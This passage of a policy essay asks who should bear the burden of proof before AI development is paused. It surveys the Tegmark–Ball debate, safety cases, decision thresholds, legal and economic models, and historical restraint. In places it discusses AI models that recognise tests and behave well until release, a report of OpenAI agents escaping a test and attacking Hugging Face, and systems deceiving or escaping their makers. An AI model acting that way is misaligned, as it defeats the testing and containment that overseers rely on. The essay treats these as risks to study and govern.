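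The words "not lifted before" set the burden of proof by making prohibition the default. If nobody proves anything, nobody may build superintelligence. The standard is unusual because good evidence isn't enough. The evidence has to persuade most of the relevant scientists, and a large and respected minority could presumably block the consensus. Under the second condition, voters could refuse a system for reasons other than safety. Even if every scientist considered it safe, they might expect it to take their jobs or simply not want it. The Wingspread group had also wanted the public to take part in the decision.

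One of Zvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met those criteria. Probably very few had both a scientific consensus and strong public support before anyone built them. The signatories can reply that they aren't proposing the test for technologies like these. Zvi, who signed, reads the statement narrowly, to mean that governments shouldn't allow an action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence until someone makes a strong case that it is wise. He points out that the statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within a few years. If they are right, he says, a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development during that time.

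Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement to put the prohibition into practice, and it would take effect much sooner. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. A company could not get an exemption for a large run by showing that its model was safe, because the limit would apply to everyone until the parties to the agreement changed it, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. So one sentence can support both a rule that hardly affects anyone yet and a rule that forbids new models of a size that companies already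 sell.

OpenAI has since used similar language about a narrower activity. In September 2026 it wrote that developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI also said any decision to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. These are close to the statement's two conditions, though a company can drop a policy it has set for itself.

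### Tegmark and Ball

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, objected to the statement as soon as it appeared. He said he would have kept quiet if it had simply said that we should never build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" part concerned him because he didn't see how research could continue under it. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, later debated him on the podcast Doom Debates, and the host, Shapira, published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

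Tegmark argued that he was asking only for what other industries already accept. A company that wants to sell a medicine or an aeroplane must satisfy independent experts that the product is safe enough, whereas an American company that built superintelligence could legally release it the same day. He said that sandwiches face more regulation. He also said that a law wouldn't have to define superintelligence. It could list the harms that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require each company to show that its system won't cause them. He expected this to shift companies' efforts toward safety. By his estimate, the leading AI developers spend about 1% of their budgets on safety, while drug companies spend far more on trials because the first to meet the standard wins the market.

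Ball replied that regulators don't normally ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials check a long list of positive statements about a plane's parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than making the manufacturer prove that the plane won't crash. Ball couldn't see what the equivalent list would be for a system that can do almost anything. He also doubted that the list would stay short, because workers and companies threatened by AI would press for a rule that a model must not eliminate jobs, and could then use the regulator to block useful technology. He thought standards work better when they are based on experience, after people have used a product and courts have dealt with the first injuries.

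Tegmark agreed that learning from accidents had worked for fire and cars. But science keeps making technology more powerful, he said, and beyond some point a single mistake is too many. We don't, for example, let supermarkets sell hydrogen bombs until one causes harm. When Ball said that a company which harmed people would be liable in court, Tegmark asked who it would pay if everyone was dead. Ball conceded the point and agreed that very unlikely but enormous harms are a classic case for policy beyond lawsuits. He preferred to act at physical bottlenecks, for example by requiring DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening is a sensible defence against one kind of attack, but it would do little about an AI system that its makers could no longer control.

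Tegmark got his main historical example wrong, which weakened his own case. He said that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused more than a hundred thousand American babies to be born without arms or legs. The usual estimate is around ten thousand affected children worldwide, and very few were American, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept the drug off the US market. So thalidomide is a better example of how requiring makers to prove safety prevents harm than of what happens without that requirement. Ball made a fair criticism of the FDA, which tests drugs for their average effect on large populations. He thinks this is the wrong method for diseases like cancer that differ from patient to patient, and the industry that has grown up around the trials makes the method hard to change.

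Ball said that any top-down system of regulation faces "a high burden of proof", but added that this didn't mean nobody had met it. Much of his disagreement with Tegmark came from their estimates of the danger. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if nobody regulates. With Tegmark's number, a pause is right whoever bears the burden. Even Ball's number could justify regulation, because a 0.01% chance of killing all eight billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, and most governments would regulate a product that killed that many. Ball could still oppose a licensing system if he thought it would barely reduce the risk, or would bring about the tyranny he fears more.

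Tegmark and Ball ended up closer on policy than the title suggests. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government. Ball imagined the Supreme Court voting on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support such a law, but the votes wouldn't worry him, because he expected the justices to clear the models. He was also open, depending on the details, to asking companies for guarantees based on tests. He feared a broader question being put to a panel of interest groups. At the end, he noted that Tegmark had spent little time defending the ban itself.

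### Can anyone prove an AI safe?

Matthew Barnett raised the most serious difficulty during the 2023 debate week, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Many people who worry about AI fear most that a system will hide its intentions, even under close examination. If a system can do this, good behaviour in tests proves little, because a deceptive system would also behave well. Barnett saw no way to prove a new system safe in a strict sense. Without an incredible breakthrough in understanding the inner workings of neural networks, he did not think developers would meet that standard in six months, and he doubted that they could in decades or perhaps even centuries. A pause that lasts until someone proves safety would therefore be an indefinite ban, even if its supporters wanted it to end.

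Barnett gave a 10–50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date, and he thought such a ban would get more dangerous with time. In 2023, 10<sup>24</sup> operations of computing cost around $1 million, and by one estimate that might eventually be enough to train a system as capable as a person. The price of computing has halved every two or three years. Even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, hardware progress alone could cancel the increase within about a decade, and better algorithms would lower the cost of training further. Barnett concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

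Barnett's conclusion follows if the standard is strict proof, and some supporters have seemed to ask for that. One of his opponents in the comments wanted permanent restrictions on any system that wasn't "pretty rigorously provably safe". But the same commenter said research would continue during a pause, and experts could approve particular forms of AI for particular uses as they learned more, much as governments banned nuclear test explosions while allowing laboratory work. Another reader thought a decades-long pause would be worthwhile for even a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. Zvi doesn't believe anyone can prove a superintelligence safe either. He wants the risk to be very low but doesn't require it to be zero, because never building a superintelligence would also have large downsides.

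Barnett's own proposals suggest that he objects to the standard of proof more than to any burden on developers. He was sympathetic to requiring licences for deploying powerful AI and to making companies buy liability insurance. Companies would have to give evidence to a regulator to get a licence and to an insurer to get an affordable premium, but they would not necessarily have to prove the impossible. He still thought that policy should start from a presumption in favour of innovation.

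### Safety cases

What the developer must provide is usually called a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer starts with a claim, such as that a model used in a certain way has less than a given chance of causing a certain harm, then divides it into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each, and states the assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should instead be a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

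This replaces proof with a number that somebody has to choose. Tegmark's model was the nuclear industry, where by his account a builder must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in every 10,000 years. Scher and colleagues argue that accepting a 10% chance of extinction is wholly inconsistent with how we manage other dangers, because we take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Yet the reader who would settle for being 80% sure would accept a 20% chance of being wrong. So even people who agree that developers must make a safety case can disagree by a factor of a hundred or more about how low the risk must be.

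Setting a tolerable level of risk also doesn't resolve Barnett's worry about deception. Suppose the limit is one catastrophic action in 10,000 tasks. If a model completes *n* independent test tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so the developer needs roughly 30,000 clean tests, which is feasible. But this calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would in use. A model that recognises tests and waits until its release to cause harm could pass all 30,000.

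A developer can try to prove safety without knowing the model's goals, by showing that it couldn't do the harm even if it tried, either because it lacks the ability or because barriers and monitors would stop it. Engineers can test a barrier by attacking it. This approach works best while the model stays in the laboratory, because customers want models that can use the internet and act on their behalf, and developers have to remove the barriers to allow that.

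OpenAI moved towards this approach after July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI therefore accepts that developers should have to justify continuing, and earlier than a drug-style rule on sales would require. It is less definite about the standard they should have to meet. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

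Some of the proposed safeguards address the deception problem. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds at which such recognition would stop further work. Developers would also use their own models to attack the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which training takes place, to find gaps before a misbehaving model does. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

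IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior people at OpenAI, such as a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. This is stricter than a majority vote, but Tegmark's rule requires experts with no money at stake, and these reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi thought the guidelines would put the industry far ahead of where it was if OpenAI fully implemented them, but he didn't know whether they would be enough.

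By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and from staff use to public release. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on containment at that stage and would train its frontier models without live internet access. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that needed more time to meet its standards. This is some evidence that a company can act on the result when its model fails a safety test, though OpenAI set the standards itself.

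Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, then proposed extending the duty to every developer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability, as InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). For the first such level, the evidence would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which OpenAI has found gets harder as models improve. If that continues, safety will become harder to prove with each new model. OpenAI complained that it had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing its own training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards,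 and it hopes that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the rules or what role governments would have. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi. That body could judge safety in place of individual developers, but the industry would still be judging itself.

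## The case for weighing costs and benefits without a burden of proof

A third group thinks that neither the advocates of a pause nor the developers should win by default when the evidence is inconclusive. The commenter who called Belrose's opening an "invalid deduction" thought that governments should pause a technology exactly when the expected benefits of a pause exceed the expected costs, even if only slightly. "Expected" here means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Under this rule, a false alarm (restraining a harmless technology) and a missed alarm (failing to restrain a harmful one) each count for exactly as much as the damage they do.

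As Belrose's critic pointed out, pauses may be rare because governments made mistakes or because few technologies were dangerous enough to need one. Even if governments judged well, the overall rate of pauses can mislead. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 new technologies could have caused a catastrophe, and that governments paused eight of those ten and nothing else. Belrose could truthfully say that governments pause fewer than 1% of new technologies, and her critic that they pause 80% of the ones that could be catastrophic. We can't tell which figure applies to AI until we know whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

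An even-handed comparison can also account for the objection to coercion that Belrose's defender raised. Someone who thinks coercion is bad in itself can add it to the costs of a pause, but they shouldn't then also demand a wide margin because of it.

### Arguing about priors instead

Yonatan Cale, another user of the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that people stop talking about the burden of proof and instead state their prior and explain it. His example is someone who says that those who want to vaccinate must prove that vaccines help, because it is unusual to put something in your body. Cale objects that this speaker assumes, without saying so, that vaccines belong with all the other things people might put in their bodies, and stops the conversation by implying that one side has no work to do. He would prefer the speaker to say: "I start out thinking that vaccines are bad, because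 I think that about most things people put in their bodies, but evidence could change my mind, and so could a better comparison." A listener could then suggest comparing a new vaccine with earlier vaccines.

For AI, Cale lists three starting points. We could begin with how often it is right to pause any new technology. We could treat AI as an extinction threat, like the object heading for Earth in the film *Don't Look Up*, and stop it unless we find reasons not to. Or we could begin with what experts recommend in polls, and ask for evidence before departing from it. Cale doesn't choose between them, and says the choice isn't easy.

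One person replied that "burden of proof" is already a reasonable shorthand for this. Someone who claims to have just seen a unicorn has the burden of proof, because as far as anyone knows there are no unicorns. A prime minister who wants to fight obesity by taxing people according to their weight has to show that the tax would do more good than harm, because most possible policies don't help. The person accepted that both examples could be restated as low priors, but thought this would lose something. The other side could answer that their own prior is high and that both beliefs are equally valid, whereas "burden of proof" is a claim about what everyone's prior should be.

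That is a fair point, but a claim about what everyone should believe needs an argument. The argument for doubting that unicorns exist is easy, since nobody has ever found a unicorn. Belrose and Elmore each have some argument for where a reasonable person should start on AI, and saying that the other has the burden of proof doesn't help anyone choose between their arguments.

Another participant applied the unicorn reasoning to AI, arguing that people who feared AI should show that near-future systems would be both lethal and effective at real tasks, since no AI system had yet tried to kill everyone and nobody knew how powerful systems would be in 10 or 20 years. I think Cale's version is more useful, because treating lethality and effectiveness as two claims with low priors lets us raise or lower the probabilities each time someone tests a new system. With a burden of proof, we also need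 somebody to decide when the worried side has met it.

A third reply defended the phrase as meaning the ordinary duty to give reasons in a debate. Cale's proposal is compatible with that duty, but Belrose needs something much stronger, because a duty to give reasons doesn't determine what a government should do when both sides have given theirs and nobody has changed their mind.

### The decision threshold

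A prior is not enough to decide whether to pause. A government also has to know how probable the harm must be before a pause is worthwhile, and this depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that continuing to develop AI is dangerous. If it is dangerous, a pause saves *D*, after subtracting what the pause itself costs. If it isn't dangerous, a pause costs *C* and achieves nothing. The expected gain is *pD* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*, so pausing has the better expected outcome when

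*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*).

This is the earlier rule, *p* > *C*/*H*, written differently. In that rule, the pause cost *C* in both cases and prevented a harm of *H*, so *D* = *H* − *C*.

For example, if *D* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1%. Belrose wants benefits that significantly outweigh the costs. If we take this to mean three times the costs, the threshold becomes 3*C*/(3*C* + *D*), or about 2.9%. Even the stricter threshold is low when *D* is so much larger than *C*, and someone who puts *p* at 10% favours a pause under both rules. If *D* and *C* are equal, the same requirement raises the threshold from 50% to 75%, which is much harder to meet.

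However, *D* is the net harm a pause would prevent, which may be far less than the harm of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do harm equal to 100*C*. If a pause would certainly prevent it, *D* is 99*C* and the threshold is 1%, as before. If a pause has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing it, *D* is 10*C* − *C* = 9*C*, and the threshold rises to 10%. If Belrose is right that a pause would make catastrophe more likely, *D* is negative, and a pause is wrong however dangerous AI is.

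Past technologies can properly enter this calculation through *p*. Someone might put *p* at 10% without considering history, then lower it to 2% after remembering how many frightening inventions turned out well. That is still above the 1% threshold, so the person favours a pause. If the person then also demands benefits three times the costs, because most new technologies turned out well, the threshold rises to 2.9% and the person opposes a pause despite having learned nothing new.

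The mistake is easier to see in odds. A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. Demanding three times the benefits has the same effect as dividing those odds by three, which gives 1 to 147, or a probability of about 0.7%. The person has therefore lowered the estimate twice for the same reason. Someone who wants a higher threshold needs a different reason.

People also disagree enormously about *p*. Ball estimated 0.01% and Tegmark 90% or more, and although they were estimating slightly different things, a legislator who has to choose a policy can't wait for them to agree. A legislator who gives Tegmark only a one-in-fifty chance of being right, and otherwise believes Ball, gets a combined probability of about 1.8%, which is above the 1% threshold. It is uncomfortable that one very worried expert can nearly settle the matter. The legislator should at least ask how good Tegmark's reasons are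 before giving him that one-in-fifty chance, and should examine *D* just as closely.

### How courts could set the standard

Burdens of proof come from the law, but a legal scholar, Kaplow (2012), reached much the same rule in *Burden of Proof*. He asked how strong evidence should have to be if the aim is to make society as well off as possible. A sensible doctor considers how likely a disease is, how much the treatment would help someone who has it, and how much it would harm someone who doesn't. Kaplow pointed out that the usual legal standards would seem absurd in medicine. They would mean operating whenever a patient is more than 50% likely to have the disease, or leaving ten sick people untreated rather than operating on one who didn't need it.

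Kaplow thinks that this comparison fits most closely when the law decides what people may do in future, as it does with driving licences, mergers and nuclear power plants. In these cases he considers three things:

1. how many of the acts that people seek permission for are harmful, and how many are harmless;
2. how likely the evidence in front of the tribunal would be if the act were harmful, and how likely if it were harmless;
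3. how much society gains by prohibiting a harmful act, and how much it loses by prohibiting a harmless one.

The tribunal multiplies the three figures for harmful acts (the base rate, the evidence and the stakes), does the same for harmless acts, and prohibits the act if the first product is larger. The ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", leaves out the stakes. In Kaplow's example, a driving examiner should want to be much surer about someone who will carry hazardous substances than about an ordinary driver.

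Under this rule, he says, the legal default is "immaterial". The law forbids people to drive until they have a licence and lets them walk around freely unless a court commits them to a hospital, but in both cases the right standard of evidence depends on the stakes. If he is right, the fact that American law now allows companies to train frontier models does not affect how strong the case for stopping them must be. It is also not enough for either side to say that the stakes are high, because the threshold stays the same if both kinds of mistake become twice as harmful.

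Some of Kaplow's assumptions fit AI badly. He assumes that the authorities can enforce a prohibition perfectly and at no cost, which nobody expects of an AI pause. He also assumes that the tribunal sees many similar cases and can learn from them how many applicants are dangerous, but there are no earlier superintelligences to learn from.

Two of the complications Kaplow discusses support Belrose's position. First, the prospect of a prohibition can discourage useful work, as when a drug company never does the research because it expects to be refused approval. Second, if a government might misuse its powers, for instance by prosecuting its opponents, a very demanding standard may be best, which Kaplow suggests may be why American criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A government could also misuse the power to shut down research, and this is a better reason for a high standard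 than the rarity of past pauses. But Kaplow also notes that a government can't easily tell in advance which cases are open to abuse, and that applying a very demanding standard to every case does its own harm.

### What a presumption can still do

Belrose's defender meant the result of a single analysis, such as the adviser's report on the professor, while her critic meant a best estimate that already allows for the analysis being wrong. An example with invented numbers shows how to get from the first to the second.

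Suppose that, before anyone analyses an AI pause in particular, we think proposals to pause a technology have an average net benefit of −10, with a standard deviation of 10, so we expect about two-thirds of them to fall between −20 and 0. An analysis of the AI pause then gives +2. If errors in such analyses also have a standard deviation of 10, the analysis deserves the same weight as our initial estimate. The best estimate is halfway between them, at −4, and we shouldn't pause. If the errors have a standard deviation of only 2, the analysis deserves 25 times as much weight as our initial estimate, because weight is inversely proportional to the square of the standard deviation. The best estimate is then about +1.5, and we should pause.

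With this prior, an analysis with a standard error of 10 has to show a net benefit of more than 10 to justify a pause, while one with a standard error of 2 has to show only more than 0.4. So Belrose's side is right that a government can sensibly reject a pause that its own advisers narrowly favour, but any positive result is enough once we have corrected for the unreliability of the analysis, as her critic says. The required margin should also shrink as the research improves, whereas always requiring benefits to "significantly outweigh" the costs keeps the margin the same.

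The result depends heavily on how much we trust the prior. Someone who doubts that bicycles and printing presses tell us much about AI might accept the average of −10 but use a standard deviation of 30. Combining that prior with the same estimate of +2 and a standard error of 10 gives +0.8, so that person should pause. And if the advisers had already taken earlier technologies into account when they arrived at +2, pulling their figure back towards −10 would again count history twice.

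I wouldn't use this arithmetic for the real decision. It assumes bell-shaped distributions, in which extreme outcomes are very rare, but people want to pause AI because they fear an extreme outcome. Still, it shows that we can be sceptical of clever arguments for a pause without placing a burden of proof on anyone.

### Waiting to learn more

In the comparison so far, the government chooses once and for all. In reality it could pause now and decide again next year, when it might know more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, is about how this changes the comparison. They considered a wilderness that people could develop but could not restore afterwards. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value, because they can still develop it once they know.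 Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists even for someone who has no particular dislike of risk.

Suppose that releasing a powerful AI system brings a gain of 10 if the system is harmless, which has a probability of 90%, and a loss of 80 if it is harmful. Nobody can undo the release. The expected value of releasing it now is 9 − 8 = +1, so releasing it now is better than never releasing it. Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the gain from a harmless system to 9, but would reveal for certain whether the system is harmless. The government would then release it only if it was harmless, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Waiting is much better than releasing now, even though releasing now has a positive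 expected value. Waiting a year and then releasing the system without the new information would be worth only 0.1, so nearly all of the value of waiting comes from what people learn.

So it matters how people would learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Belrose thinks AI is different, because researchers learn how to make AI systems safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, she treats the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an accidental pause. Safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they produced theory, philosophical arguments and a few toy experiments. She thinks most of this work was useless or misleading. If she is right, waiting a year would teach us little, and in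 my example it would be better to release the system now.

Her comparison is useful but not very close. A pause would leave researchers with all the existing models, which are far more capable than anything they had in 2019. They could learn a lot from those models, though perhaps not how a much stronger one would behave. In the example, waiting can also be better than releasing now even if the year probably won't settle the question, as long as the chance that it will is more than about 11%.

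### A model of gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage proportional to how good the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

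People in this economy don't know whether a disaster is coming, but they grow more confident with every year in which none occurs. A sector should start using the new technology when

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*.

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *L* is the total future loss if it couldn't, with later losses discounted. As *μ* falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, adoption becomes worthwhile for more sectors, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

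To see how long this might take, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk that they cite from a survey of AI experts. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability then falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that damages would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, the best course is to take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere, and if it improves by 3.8% a year, almost 60 years.

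A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Its potential for damage also grows faster. And when output is growing quickly, most of the benefit lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of it, while an irreversible disaster would lose a great deal. The result holds only if the potential damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner, though still gradually.

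In this model, unregulated companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A government could correct this by taxing each sector for the damage its companies would otherwise ignore. If it can't tailor taxes to each sector, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Acemoglu and Lensman arrive at this temporary ban by comparing costs and benefits, without first deciding who has the burden of proof.

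However, the ban in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is a ban on use. The new technology keeps improving even if no sector uses it, and people learn about its dangers at the same rate however widely it is used. A halt to training would stop the improvement and might stop much of the learning. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use a technology safely, or might increase the risk, and they leave both possibilities for later work. The disaster in their model also damages the economy without ending it. They describe the model as a first attempt and say the right numbers are hugely uncertain, so I wouldn't rely on the figure of 40 or 60 years. The case for moving gradually is stronger, at least for deciding when to use AI where it would be hard to remove.

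### What waiting can destroy

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever choice we can reverse, which may not be a pause, although people often assume it is. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A pause could prove impossible to lift, and patients could die during it.

The calculation should include both the chance of learning from a pause and the chance that the pause never ends. Suppose that in my example a year of waiting has only a 20% chance of settling whether the system is harmful. Waiting is then worth 1.7, still more than the 1 from releasing the system now. If there is also a 50% chance that the pause is permanent, and a permanent pause is worth nothing, the value of waiting halves to 0.85. Releasing the system is then better, though someone who counted only the irreversible harm from AI would still have chosen to wait.

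The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed attempt to count the losses from waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient might die on the operating table, but will certainly die without treatment. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of the causes.

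His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person now has about 40 years left. If superintelligence allowed everyone to keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that it kills everyone at once. Launching it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means that *x* must be below about 97%.

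If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same arithmetic would give a limit of about 33%.

The 97% figure is a break-even point for one measure, and Bostrom doesn't recommend taking such a risk. Few people would stake their lives on a 3% chance of living much longer, and he finds that somewhat longer delays are optimal when he allows for this reluctance. He also considers only people alive now. As he notes, he showed in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely and future generations also counted. He advises readers at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* not to fixate on the specific numbers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a much lower figure, finding that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It adds that selfish people who value their own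 survival should be willing to gamble more.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for rushing towards superintelligence abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks AI might well kill him before he is 65, so he has the interests of people alive today in mind too.

If safety research can make AI less dangerous over time, Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He expects safety research to progress fastest after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers could then study the system itself. He therefore often favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months or years. This plan is nearly the opposite of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 proposal to pause training. It would also be very dangerous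 if the system could escape or deceive its makers before they decided to release it.

In his most elaborate version, Bostrom drops the fixed delay. The decision-maker starts by treating seven risk levels from 1% to 99%, which average 50%, as equally likely, and then tests the system repeatedly as safety research improves it. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails a given test 20% of the time. The decision-maker launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. Neither side has to prove anything to a fixed standard, because each result changes the estimate of the risk. But this works only if more dangerous systems fail more often, and a system that knew it was being tested could pass despite being dangerous. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

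## Which technologies were paused, and how the pauses ended

Belrose's argument starts from the claim that governments don't enforce pauses on most new technologies. Several researchers have looked for exceptions and found many. These exceptions are evidence that people sometimes hold technologies back, but they don't show whether people were right to do so, since a foolish ban is also a form of restraint.

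### Three overlapping lists

Grace sensed that many people worried about AI saw slowing it down as radical and unheard-of. She answered that the world "barely pursues any technologies". For example, nobody builds machines for spreading caviar on roads, because nobody wants them. She thinks an AI that would probably destroy its makers belongs in the same category.

Grace also listed ten kinds of technology that she guesses are valuable and that people have slowed drastically because of safety or ethical concerns. They include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, new recreational drugs and much medical research. The FDA, for instance, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although by her figures the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year. She claims that people commonly slow technologies down to be careful, even when they are probably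 being too careful. She doesn't claim that all this caution was wise.

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, has studied a few cases more closely in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project covers cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then pick a promising one to investigate. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often people resist such temptations, because nobody is collecting the cases in which they gave in.

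Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for AI Impacts, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* roughly estimates what people gave up in each. Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere) might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have saved a similar sum and 100,000 to a million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic. Nuclear power might have saved $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year in the countries that turned against it. The same page lists eleven other plausible cases, including airships and some uses of nuclear explosions, that AI Impacts had not investigated.

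AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from the three cases. Social norms did much to hold the technologies back, especially where those norms reinforced enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the FDA would have risked its whole standing in medicine, a far worse penalty than a fine. Scientists had the most influence early on. Climate researchers treated geoengineering as taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke it. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Regulators expect blame if they approve something that goes wrong and little credit if it goes well.

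The biggest doubt about these cases is who would have received the gains. If COVID vaccines had arrived two months earlier, many more people would have lived, but Pfizer might not have earned much more, since demand wasn't changing that quickly. So the financial incentive that people resisted may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

Maas, who worked on AI governance at the University of Cambridge, has compiled a much longer list, with about 160 candidate cases. He says that many of them need much further analysis, and he calls his own scores for the strength of each case subjective. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, he sorted cases of long delay by their apparent cause:

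1. Nobody saw the opportunity. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
2. Inventors and investors were unsure of the law. For centuries the English built no mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.
3. Local taste was against it. Electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in America in the 1900s, then declined because buyers found petrol cars more masculine.
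4. The government decided against it. Maas's example is a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns.
5. Officials fought among themselves, which delayed India's nuclear weapons and the first Soviet long-range missiles.
6. Earlier choices had already absorbed the money and attention. Neural networks may have lost decades because computer hardware favoured a rival approach to AI.

Maas also lists technologies that people planned and then abandoned. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a ten-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but no one built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

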